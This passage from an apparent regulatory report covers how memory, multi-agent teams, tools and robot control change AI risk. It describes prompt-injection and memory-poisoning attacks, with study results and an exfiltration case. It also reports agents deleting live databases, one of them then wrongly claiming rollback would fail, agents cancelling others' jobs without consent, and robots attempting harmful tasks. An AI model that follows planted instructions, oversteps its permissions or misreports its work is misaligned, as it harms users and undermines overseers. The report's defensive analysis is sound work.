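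Results on memory depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Son, Han and colleagues (2026) switched a system's long-term store on and off across eight pairs of tests, with 100 questions in each arm. The store changed accuracy by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.1 to +4.6), which they could not distinguish from zero. They argue that such tests were unlikely to detect an effect, because each question came with its own evidence and was unrelated to the others, and the store contained relevant information for only about a quarter of them.

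Their earlier attempts had seemed to show large benefits. One 37-point gain came from an error in extracting the answers, which they had fixed only in the version with memory. In another case, the memory store already contained the system's own earlier answers to the test questions. A regulator given a supplier's figures on memory should ask whether the supplier emptied the store before testing and whether the two versions differed only in memory.

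Memory has large effects when later tasks depend on earlier ones. *AI YOU Town* (2026) reports a test of 300 questions about long conversations, in which removing memory lowered GPT-5.4's average score from 0.63 to 0.42. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), cites an experiment on linked tasks spread over several sessions. Completion fell from over 80% to about 45% when the researchers replaced an active memory system with a long input containing the history. Memory can therefore improve performance even when the model could in principle reread the full history.

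*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) has the cleanest design. It paused agents partway through a task and continued each run in three versions: with the agent's own notes, with blank notes, and with notes from a different task. Compared with the agent's own notes, blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points and notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5. Everything else was identical, so the content of the notes must have caused the difference.

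Stored notes, or memories, can also change how a model behaves. *PersistBench* (2026) measures sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers searched for memories that cause trouble, so the failure rates describe a worst case. They ranged from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rates dropped sharply when the researchers swapped in memories from other test cases, which shows that the original memories caused most of the failures.

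### More agents

A developer can also add more agents, each running the same model. This adds labour and, in experiments, has also changed how the agents behave.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the builder had to choose a compromise. In some runs the builder was a single agent, and in others it was a team of one project manager and eight coders, all using the same model.

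With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Programs that missed more cases also spent less, so the teams had mostly chosen a different trade-off between catching cases and saving money, which is a change in propensity more than a loss of skill. The pattern did not hold on a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest drop on that task, at 3 points, while the other models dropped by 12 to 17. A regulator could not have predicted a team's result on one task from the single-agent score or from the team's result on the other task.

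Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. After adjusting for those three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage over the team shrank from 24 points to 4. This adjustment can't establish cause, and the same behaviours explained much less on the news task. Changing how the teams worked gave stronger evidence. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and giving everyone a written safety specification brought the teams back to the single-agent level on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

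In many real settings the agents will serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving every user with a group in which each user had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios and five models. In one setting, the users were researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't.

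The agents' behavior also changed, in different ways for each model. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. These interventions were usually associated with better results for the group, so a test that scored only the group's total would have rewarded them.

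The comparison changes two things at once, because a coordinator sees every request while a separate agent starts with only its own user's. Some of the harm came from how messages reached the agents. In group food orders and bookings, a user's special request had been sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but it was in that agent's input at the crucial moment in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73% then honoured the request, compared with 46% when rerun without the check. In a clinic-booking setting, better instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the 84% that the coordinator reached without those instructions.

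### Revealing an ability or adding one

Someone who thinks the danger lies in the model can accept all these numbers and still object that a scaffold only reveals what the model could already do. If capability means what a model can do when someone uses it well, this is nearly true by definition, because any improvement from a better scaffold means that nobody was using the model well before. One way to test the objection is to ask whether the model could have succeeded without the added component, given enough time, attempts and good instructions.

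GPT-5.4's results on the research-code tasks seem to show a change of scaffold revealing ability the model already had. It scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting, so the low score mainly reflected a poor match between the model and CORE-Agent. The large token budgets also seem to have revealed existing ability, since the extra computation used the same weights. But models that were told whether their answers were correct also received outside information, and the gain from that information is harder to credit to the model.

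Private information is the clearest example of something other components add to a model. No prompt can make the model produce the family's March electricity bill, because the bill was never in the training data. The experiment with blank and mismatched notes is evidence that memory also adds something the model lacks. If the notes had only prompted the model to use an ability it already had, notes from another task might have worked nearly as well.

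Most tools fall between, and the comparison by Guo and colleagues is a good template for testing them. An evaluator lists the tasks that the system solves only with the tool, then gives the model the same number of tokens and many attempts to solve them without it. If the model eventually succeeds, the tool made success more reliable but did not extend what was possible. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The evaluator could easily mistake a rare ability for a missing one.

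Newer models gain more from long runs, but this interaction doesn't show whether they have more hidden ability to reveal or are better at using what the run supplies.

Who can obtain a part often matters more to a regulator than whether the part reveals an ability or adds it. Anyone with access to a model can buy 50 million tokens or download a scaffold, so pre-release tests should include both. A connection to a family's bank account is different because only the family can grant it, and testing the model more thoroughly will not show what happens when they do.

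## How tools and memory create hazards together

The family approves each new connection separately, but some hazards appear only when several connections are combined. The best-known example requires only a mailbox, a stranger who writes to it and a way for the assistant to send information out. It can arise even when every part works correctly and no bank account is connected.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

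The programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into handing over the private data.

The trick is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read while doing a task for someone else. The scaffold joins the family's request, the standing instructions and the text of the emails into a single sequence of tokens. Models follow instructions in that sequence and can't reliably distinguish those that came from the person they are working for. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking,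 where the attacker addresses the model directly and tries to get output its developer has forbidden.

Suppose a stranger emails the family an instruction to gather their bank letters and forward them. The assistant reads it when someone asks for a summary of the day's mail. If the assistant can only read mail, the worst result is probably a strange summary. If it can only browse the web, it has no letters to give away. But if it can both read the mailbox and send email, it may follow the instruction, even though every part works as its maker intended. Removing any one of Willison's three properties prevents the leak but makes the assistant less useful to the family.

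| The family removes | Link it breaks | What the attacker can still do | What the family loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data, by giving the assistant a new, empty mailbox | The assistant has nothing worth stealing | Cause false answers or unwanted messages | Help with existing bills and letters |
| Untrusted content, by passing on mail from approved senders only | The instruction never reaches the model | Write from an approved sender's hijacked account | Summaries of mail from anyone new |
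| The way out, by blocking outgoing mail and web requests | The letters can't leave | Distort the summary that the family reads | Replies, bookings and web searches |

Vendors usually respond to reported attacks by blocking the route through which data left, which Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, calls the easiest of the trifecta's three parts to remove. Finding every such route is harder. Any tool that requests a web page can send data out in the address, and so can loading an image. Anthropic had limited Claude's page-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but the tool also followed links inside pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used this gap to build a test site that extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

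OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, also limits outgoing requests. Injected instructions can still reach the model and make its answers wrong.

MCP makes it easy to assemble the dangerous combination by accident. A user can take a mail tool from one maker and a browser from another, and neither maker controls what the other's tool does. A single product can also have all three properties. GitHub's official MCP server could read public messages that anyone could write, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

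Newer models may be much harder to trick. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts in July 2026 against three Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode, where automatic checks replace most requests for human approval. None succeeded. If the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% (3/720). But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and real attackers adapt. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack hidden in a software package that the agent has an ordinary reason to install.

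### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to supply another reliable check.

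Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes actions that change something without revealing secrets, such as paying the forged invoice or opening the front door. The rule therefore covers attackers who want money or entry as well as those who want data.

The family's assistant could comply in three ways. With A and B, it reads all their mail and the bank balance, then drafts payments for someone to approve. With B and C, it pays without asking but reads bills only from senders the family has verified. With A and C, it can search the web and fill in forms, but in a clean browser with no saved passwords and no access to the mailbox. Meta also allows an agent to switch between these combinations during a session. It might search the internet first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

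Human approval is a weak point in Meta's rule, and Meta gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it. Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid participants by replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while Anthropic calculates that its auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic's comparison favours its own product, but the participants' refusal rate is low enough to matter to a regulator who plans to rely on a confirmation button.

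The rule also treats each property as present or absent. An assistant has property C whether its spending limit is €50 or €50,000, though the higher limit allows a loss a thousand times larger. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

Memory causes a different problem because it carries information between sessions. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, so nothing from the previous session remains in the model's input. But the household assistant's scaffold adds saved notes to that input. In a Monday session with no power to act, the assistant could read a stranger's email and save a note from it. In a Thursday session with no access to strangers' mail, it could use that note to pay a bill. A developer who looked at either session alone would find only two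 of Meta's three properties.

### What persistent memory changes

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent stores a planted instruction and how often it later acts on it. The researchers built 12 personal-assistant scenarios, in areas such as email and banking, and ran five models in Nanobot, an open-source agent. Nanobot adds a memory file to the model's input in every session. It also keeps a list of scheduled tasks and runs the model at intervals to carry them out, even if no user is present. After each planting attempt, the researchers ran five new sessions without the attacker's text.

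| Model | Stored in memory | Acted on in fifth later session | Stored as a scheduled task | Carried out at fifth wake-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5 | 25.0% | 11.1% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.2% | 36.1% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 41.7% | 93.3% | 70.0% |

The percentages are shares of 36 attempts for memory and 30 for scheduled tasks. GPT-5.4 therefore stored only three memories and one task, but it acted on all four. The models differed greatly in what they stored, and most usually acted on an instruction once it was in a file.

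Xu and colleagues found no measurable decay over the five sessions. This is weak evidence about months of ordinary use, because the files did not change and each session nearly repeated the one before. More worryingly, when the researchers told three of the models that they could inspect and edit their stored files, none changed or deleted any entries. General advice to treat stored text with caution helped two of the three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped storing planted instructions altogether, but Qwen3 stored more of them than before.

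*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what a user would notice. In one of its 288 cases, an imported note contains a rule that future expense summaries should name a different company as the recipient of a payment. The researchers remove the note, start a new session and ask for a routine summary. The agent produces a complete, orderly summary that names the wrong company.

The tests covered GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent products, OpenClaw and Claude Code. When an agent had stored a rule from outside material, its later decision followed that rule in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the pairing of model and product. In 56% of cases on average, the agent made the wrong decision but finished the task with no visible irregularity, so a tester who checked only for task completion would have passed these runs.

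These rates leave out cases in which the agent stored nothing. The opening task also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which probably made it more likely to store a rule, and both models are now old. A smaller experiment used the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 and counted every case. The model followed an instruction in a web-page image in 40% of later sessions, and made the same choice in 2.5% when the image did not contain the instruction. In another experiment, GPT-5 did unrelated work between the planting of a rule and the test. After four sessions of this work, the share of initially stored rules that it followed fell from 70% to 60%, so planted rules become somewhat less effective as the agent does other work.

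The two studies give different evidence on whether the model or the surrounding software matters more. In Wang and colleagues' main test, switching models changed the rate by 1 to 3 percentage points, while switching agent products changed it by 13 to 17. Xu and colleagues kept the software the same and found that models ranged from storing almost nothing to storing nearly everything. Wang and colleagues compared only two models, and their two products differed in tools as well as memory. A regulator can't use either result to decide how much weight to give models and software in general, but both are good reasons to test the specific combination a supplier sells.

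Chu surveyed work up to April 2026 and found no benchmark covering threats that develop across sessions. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) has since reported that agents with low attack rates within a single interaction can remain vulnerable across several. It compared conversation history, memory and reusable skills (saved procedures for doing a task) and found skills the most vulnerable overall.

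The planted item can look like an ordinary fact rather than an instruction. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes how outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save invented facts about the user, which could influence later answers and tool use. In the household assistant's memory, a false note that the landlord has changed banks would look much like the true notes stored with it.

Lasting errors can also occur without an attacker. If the assistant misreads an account number and saves it, the mistake can affect every later payment that uses the saved number. Shared memory can spread an error or a private detail to other people. *PerMIT* (2026) notes that shared memory can contaminate other users' sessions without an adversary. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which searches of a pooled store returned entries belonging to another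 user. Keeping separate stores or checking who owned each entry could prevent this.

Even with one user, information given for one purpose can affect answers about something else. *PersistBench* tested 18 models on 200 questions where the stored notes included irrelevant facts from another part of the user's life. A model failed a question if these facts inappropriately influenced any of its three answers. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. Notes about education often influenced answers about health.

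Like the benchmark's sycophancy results, these rates are for a worst case. The researchers gave the models no tools, so the irrelevant detail appeared only on the user's own screen. An assistant that emails the landlord could include the same detail. One strict filter cut the average leakage rate from 50% to zero, but raised the failure rate on questions that needed stored notes from 20% to 97%.

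A tool can also serve as memory, so a regulator can't assume that removing the part labelled "memory" removes the function. The memory-security survey describes a study in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory interface. Some of the agents used a document-editing tool to pass the goals to later agents through shared files.

### Tools that read, reason and act

How common these combinations become depends partly on which tools people install. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 public MCP tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 and sorted them by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. In the household, examples of the three types could be a mailbox search, a calculator and a payment service.

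| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |

Stein started with 73,338 possible servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery. After removing duplicates, entries with no GitHub stars and entries that were not working descriptions of a server, Stein had 19,388 servers, most of which offered several tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each tool as one of the three kinds. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

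The research measured use by download records from two software registries. By that measure, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because people installed more tools for controlling browsers and whole computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, gives 24% as the starting figure. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

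The direction is fairly clear, but "65% of use" overstates what the data show. Stein found downloads for only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total. A download records an installation, even if an agent never calls the tool. The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a family installed a server with one tool for reading a calendar and nine for changing it, the count would include nine uses of action tools even if the assistant only ever read the calendar.

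Public repositories also omit tools that companies build for themselves, and download records miss many of the remotely hosted connectors that ordinary users switch on inside a chat product. Software developers are heavily represented, since software and IT servers account for 90% of downloads. Stein suggests that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. For the hazards in this section, the biggest gap is that the census counts tools separately, so it can't show how many agents have a mailbox, a browser and a payment tool at the same time.

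Stein's three kinds describe what a tool does directly, not what it adds when combined with other tools. A browser used only for reading can still send data out by including it in a web address. The classification also counts memory tools as reasoning tools, so a rule that applied only to action tools would miss the memory tool that carried the planted notes. General-purpose tools such as browsers are even harder to classify by risk, and their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% over the period.

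### Deletions without an attacker

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live company database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put a freeze on changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Afterwards it told him, wrongly, that the rollback function would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

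The freeze instruction could influence the agent's behavior, but the agent's permissions still gave it access to the live database. Replit responded in part by changing those permissions, automatically separating development databases from live ones so that a similar mistake during development should damage only test data. It also announced work on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

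The Rule of Two would not have prevented this accident. The rule permits an agent to have both access to a live system and the power to change it (properties B and C), as long as no untrusted content reaches the agent. One of Meta's own examples of a compliant design is an internal coding agent that has exactly those two properties and runs with little human approval. Meta does say that the rule doesn't sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes and excessive privileges.

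A similar accident occurred in April 2026, when an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 caused a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, a rental-management platform, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The Daily WTF quotes the founder as saying that the agent had found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete stored data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

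Abdelwahab writes on the blog of Railway, the hosting company, that customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. The agent made its request through software. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to software requests, and Tom's Hardware reports that it is also reassessing how narrowly customers can limit what a token can do. Had the delay applied to the agent's deletion, PocketOS could have reversed it whichever model had sent the request.

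## AI systems that control machines

Railway could recover the data that PocketOS lost, but physical damage is often permanent. When a model controls an actuator, the severity of a mistake depends on how hard and fast the machine moves, whether anyone can undo the result, and who is nearby.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers the safety of machinery, the European Commission must consider several factors when deciding which kinds of machine need the strictest checks. These include how severe and reversible an injury would be, how many people it could affect, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. All of these depend on the machine and its surroundings, which the company that trained the model may know nothing about.

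### The same mistake with different equipment

Suppose a model sends a stop command two seconds late. The figures below are invented but realistic.

| Equipment | What happens in two seconds | What the harm depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Small robot arm moving at 0.25 metres a second | It travels 50 cm | What it is holding, and whether a hand is in the way |
| Car moving at 50 km/h | It travels 28 metres | Who is on the road |
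| Valve releasing 5 kg of chlorine a second | 10 kg of gas escapes | Ventilation, and how many people are breathing the air |

A moving object has kinetic energy of ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A robot arm with 2 kg of moving parts has about 0.06 joules at 0.25 m/s, while a 1,500 kg car has about 145,000 joules at 50 km/h, over two million times as much. The danger from a gas valve comes from the gas behind it. A weak motor can turn the valve, so a rule that graded actuators by power alone would put it in the same class as a toy.

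*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot, and any device connected to the internet. A developer can test how often its model sends a wrong command, but can't judge how severe the harm would be without knowing what the command will move.

### What robot tests measure

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models operate a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and a camera on its head. Each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, then attempted the tasks with new room layouts and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts.

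Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models earned full marks for crossing a warehouse without moving the packages in it. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. Astra, which scored highest for completing tasks, was one of the seven.

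The equipment and software around the model have a large effect on these results. Robocurve, a company that tests robots, gave Astra new control software for a task in which a pair of real arms had to stand three bottles upright. Success rose from 5 attempts in 10 to 10 in 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The new software let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands in a single response. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the change probably affects safety as well as usefulness, since the arms can now do more between the model's decisions.

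Anthropic found in July 2026 that models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller. Performance also depended on the robot's body in Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test described in Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*. With free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 finished 5 of 16 complete workflows, such as making a drink. None of the nine models tested finished any when they had to use a simulated robot with a body and the usual limits on its movement.

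Companies also build models specifically for robots, and a model's success rate on one task doesn't carry over to another. In Google DeepMind's own tests, a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2 model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. A success rate also doesn't show how the other attempts failed, since dropping the bulb and hitting a bystander would each count as one failure.

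Robots can also behave unexpectedly in new surroundings. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot from Fauna Robotics that could walk on almost every surface but tripped on a textured, extremely high-friction carpet. The company's engineers then bought several carpets.

### Doing a task well and doing it safely

In September 2026 Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test of whether models would carry out dangerous instructions with real robot arms. The five tasks were stabbing a baby doll, placing a can of compressed air on a burner, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, putting a power bank in a pot of water, and pouring liquids labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Robocurve ran each task 20 times with each of three models, for a total of 100 trials per model. The table gives the results reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled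 robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

| Model | Refused for safety | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

MolmoAct2, a specialised robot model, never refused a task, but it was bad at using the arms and had completed none of 100 harmless tasks in another Robocurve test eight days earlier. A regulator who counted only completed harmful tasks would therefore rank it as the safest.

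The chance that a dangerous instruction is carried out is the chance that the model attempts it multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. For Astra that is 0.97 × 0.62, or about 60%. If better control software let it complete everything it tried, as happened with the bottles, the figure would rise to 97% with no change in the model. Failures in execution are a poor safeguard because engineers are working hard to eliminate them.

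All 20 of Fable's refusals were on the doll task, and it attempted every trial of the other four tasks. Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026) explains that the instruction did not name the doll, so the model, which saw a doll and some bread, had to work out that "not the bread" meant the doll. Astra carried out the movement in 17 of 20 trials. The doll task had the only instruction with a violent word and the only scene with a human-like target, so nobody can tell which of the two Fable responded to.

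The test used five staged scenes with one wording each, so it doesn't show how often robots in homes or factories would do such things. About 8% of the trials ended because an arm overheated. Still, earlier research had similar results. According to Lindahl (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and King's College London found that models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* reports that other researchers got a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as film dialogue.

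### Limits that don't depend on the model

*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) concludes from RoboHarm that a model's refusals are a weak safety boundary and that machines also need hard limits. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* recommends a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* similarly proposes keeping authority over safety outside the AI model.

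Such limits can work without any trust in the model. The designer has to show that a limiter keeps the machine's movement within safe bounds for every possible command, including those from a confused model or an attacker. Since the argument doesn't depend on which commands the model will send, it still holds after someone replaces the model. Examples of limiters include a motor too weak to crush a finger, a steel stop that blocks an arm's path, and a separate circuit that cuts the power above a set speed.

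An independent limiter can also react much faster than a large model. Suppose a sensor has to stop an arm before it touches someone walking towards it. The sensor must detect the person at a distance of at least

d = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_m t_r + b,

where v_p is the person's speed, v_m the arm's speed, t_r the time before braking starts, t_s the time that braking takes and b the distance the arm covers while braking. If the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the arm moves at 1 metre a second, the sensor reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then stops in 0.3 seconds over 15 cm, d is about 0.9 metres. If stopping depended on a model that took three seconds to respond while the arm kept moving, d would be about 8.4 metres, more than the length of most kitchens. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time to think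 about its next movement, and quotes a researcher who considers it too slow to react to sudden changes.

Limits on force also prevent useful work. A robot too weak to hurt anyone can't loosen a rusted bolt or help lift someone who has fallen. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) found a similar problem with a safeguard in a model's instructions. The researchers added Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human, and told the model to return zero force whenever it might break the law. This reduced harmful behaviour but also blocked helpful tasks that needed force. With a physical limit, an engineer can at least measure the threshold and set it for a particular job.

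### Permitted movements at the wrong time

Limits on force, speed and reach would probably have stopped few of the RoboHarm tasks. A small kitchen arm that can put bread in a toaster can also put a screwdriver in it, with about the same force, speed and reach. Pouring bleach into ammonia takes no more force than pouring milk into coffee. A person could fall even if a robot took away their crutches slowly and gently.

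The household assistant's lock has the same weakness. Its motor can move the bolt only a few centimetres, but any limit on the motor that stopped it from opening the door to a burglar would also stop it from opening the door to a daughter. In a chemical plant, an operator may open a valve to 30% every day, but the same movement can kill a maintenance worker who is inside the tank.

Engineers handle some of these cases with an interlock, a device that permits a movement only under certain conditions. An interlock might keep a valve shut while the tank's hatch is open, whatever commands arrive. But someone has to foresee the danger and install a sensor that detects it. This is manageable in a plant with a known set of valves and procedures, but much harder for a household robot that accepts any request, because nobody can list every combination of objects it should keep apart.

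Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. An emergency brake suits a robotic arm in a factory, but a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and a robot that freezes while supporting a patient may trap them. The designer has to choose a safe state for each machine, and sometimes for each stage of a task.

The model must also be unable to change a machine's safety limits. If the assistant can change a robot's maximum speed through the same connection it uses to move the robot, the limit still depends on the model. Laurente-Ticong advises companies to leave a machine's safety limits unchanged when they try faster control software. This is easier to guarantee when the limits are in separate hardware.

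### How EU machinery law treats parts and whole machines

The EU regulation applies mainly to assembled machines. It defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application and fitted with a drive system other than human or animal effort. An electric motor sold alone is outside the regulation's scope if EU rules on electrical equipment cover it, but it comes under the regulation once it is part of a machine. A group of machines also counts as one machine if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole.

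The regulation also covers partly completed machinery, which can't perform a specific application until someone builds it into something else. A typical example is a bare robot arm sold for a production line. A factory that combines an arm, a gripper and a control system for its own use can count as the manufacturer of the finished machine. This partly closes the gap left by a rule that applies only when somebody sells the complete system. The regulation may not help the family, because it excludes many household appliances that electrical safety rules cover.

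Safety components still get special treatment. A safety component is a physical or digital part, including software, that a company sells separately to perform a safety function. Its failure would endanger people, but the machine could operate without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A camera system that detects people and stops a robot arm can qualify. A model that only determines the arm's movements does not, because it is not designed to perform a safety function.

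Whether AI performs a safety function affects who inspects it. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess. One is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and another is machines with such a system built in. The strictest check therefore applies to AI that protects people from the machine, while AI that drives the machine is assessed with the rest of it, usually by the manufacturer. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a component with weights fixed before sale counts.

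The EU's AI Act defines "safety component" more broadly than the machinery regulation does. In the amended text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the term includes any part whose failure endangers people or property, even if the part has no protective purpose. A model that moves a machine's heavy arm could therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the machinery regulation. It would count as high-risk on this ground only if the machine also needed an outside assessment for health and safety reasons. The amendments exclude AI used solely for convenience, performance or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

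These amendments come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026. Previously, the maker of a machine with high-risk AI had to meet the full requirements of both the AI Act and the machinery regulation. The Omnibus removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for such machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess the AI safety component under one law and then the complete machine under the other, because the assessment of the machine will cover both.

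The Commission still has to write the replacement requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires it to add rules on high-risk AI to the machinery regulation that reflect those in the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. The machinery regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, so for about 18 months machines will have to meet its general safety requirements without the new AI rules. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028, so machinery is not behind other products. EUROGIP notes that the actual level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

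Assessing the machine as a whole makes sense for the hazards described here, since the danger from a late command depends on the arm, its tool and the people nearby. It works less well for a general-purpose robot, because the legal definition assumes a "specific application" and a manufacturer can test an arm that packs car parts far more thoroughly than one that will do whatever its owner asks.

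### Autonomous weapons

The machinery regulation excludes weapons and machines designed for military purposes. Government definitions of autonomous weapons depend even more on the complete system. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (2023) covers weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A drone, a camera and a model that recognises vehicles all have civilian uses, and their combination meets the definition only when it includes a weapon and can choose what to attack.

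The directive's definition doesn't require machine learning, so an older gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles can meet it. A system with a far more advanced model can fall outside it if a soldier has to approve each target. Human approval therefore determines the classification under the directive, even if the soldier has two seconds to decide and approves nearly every target.

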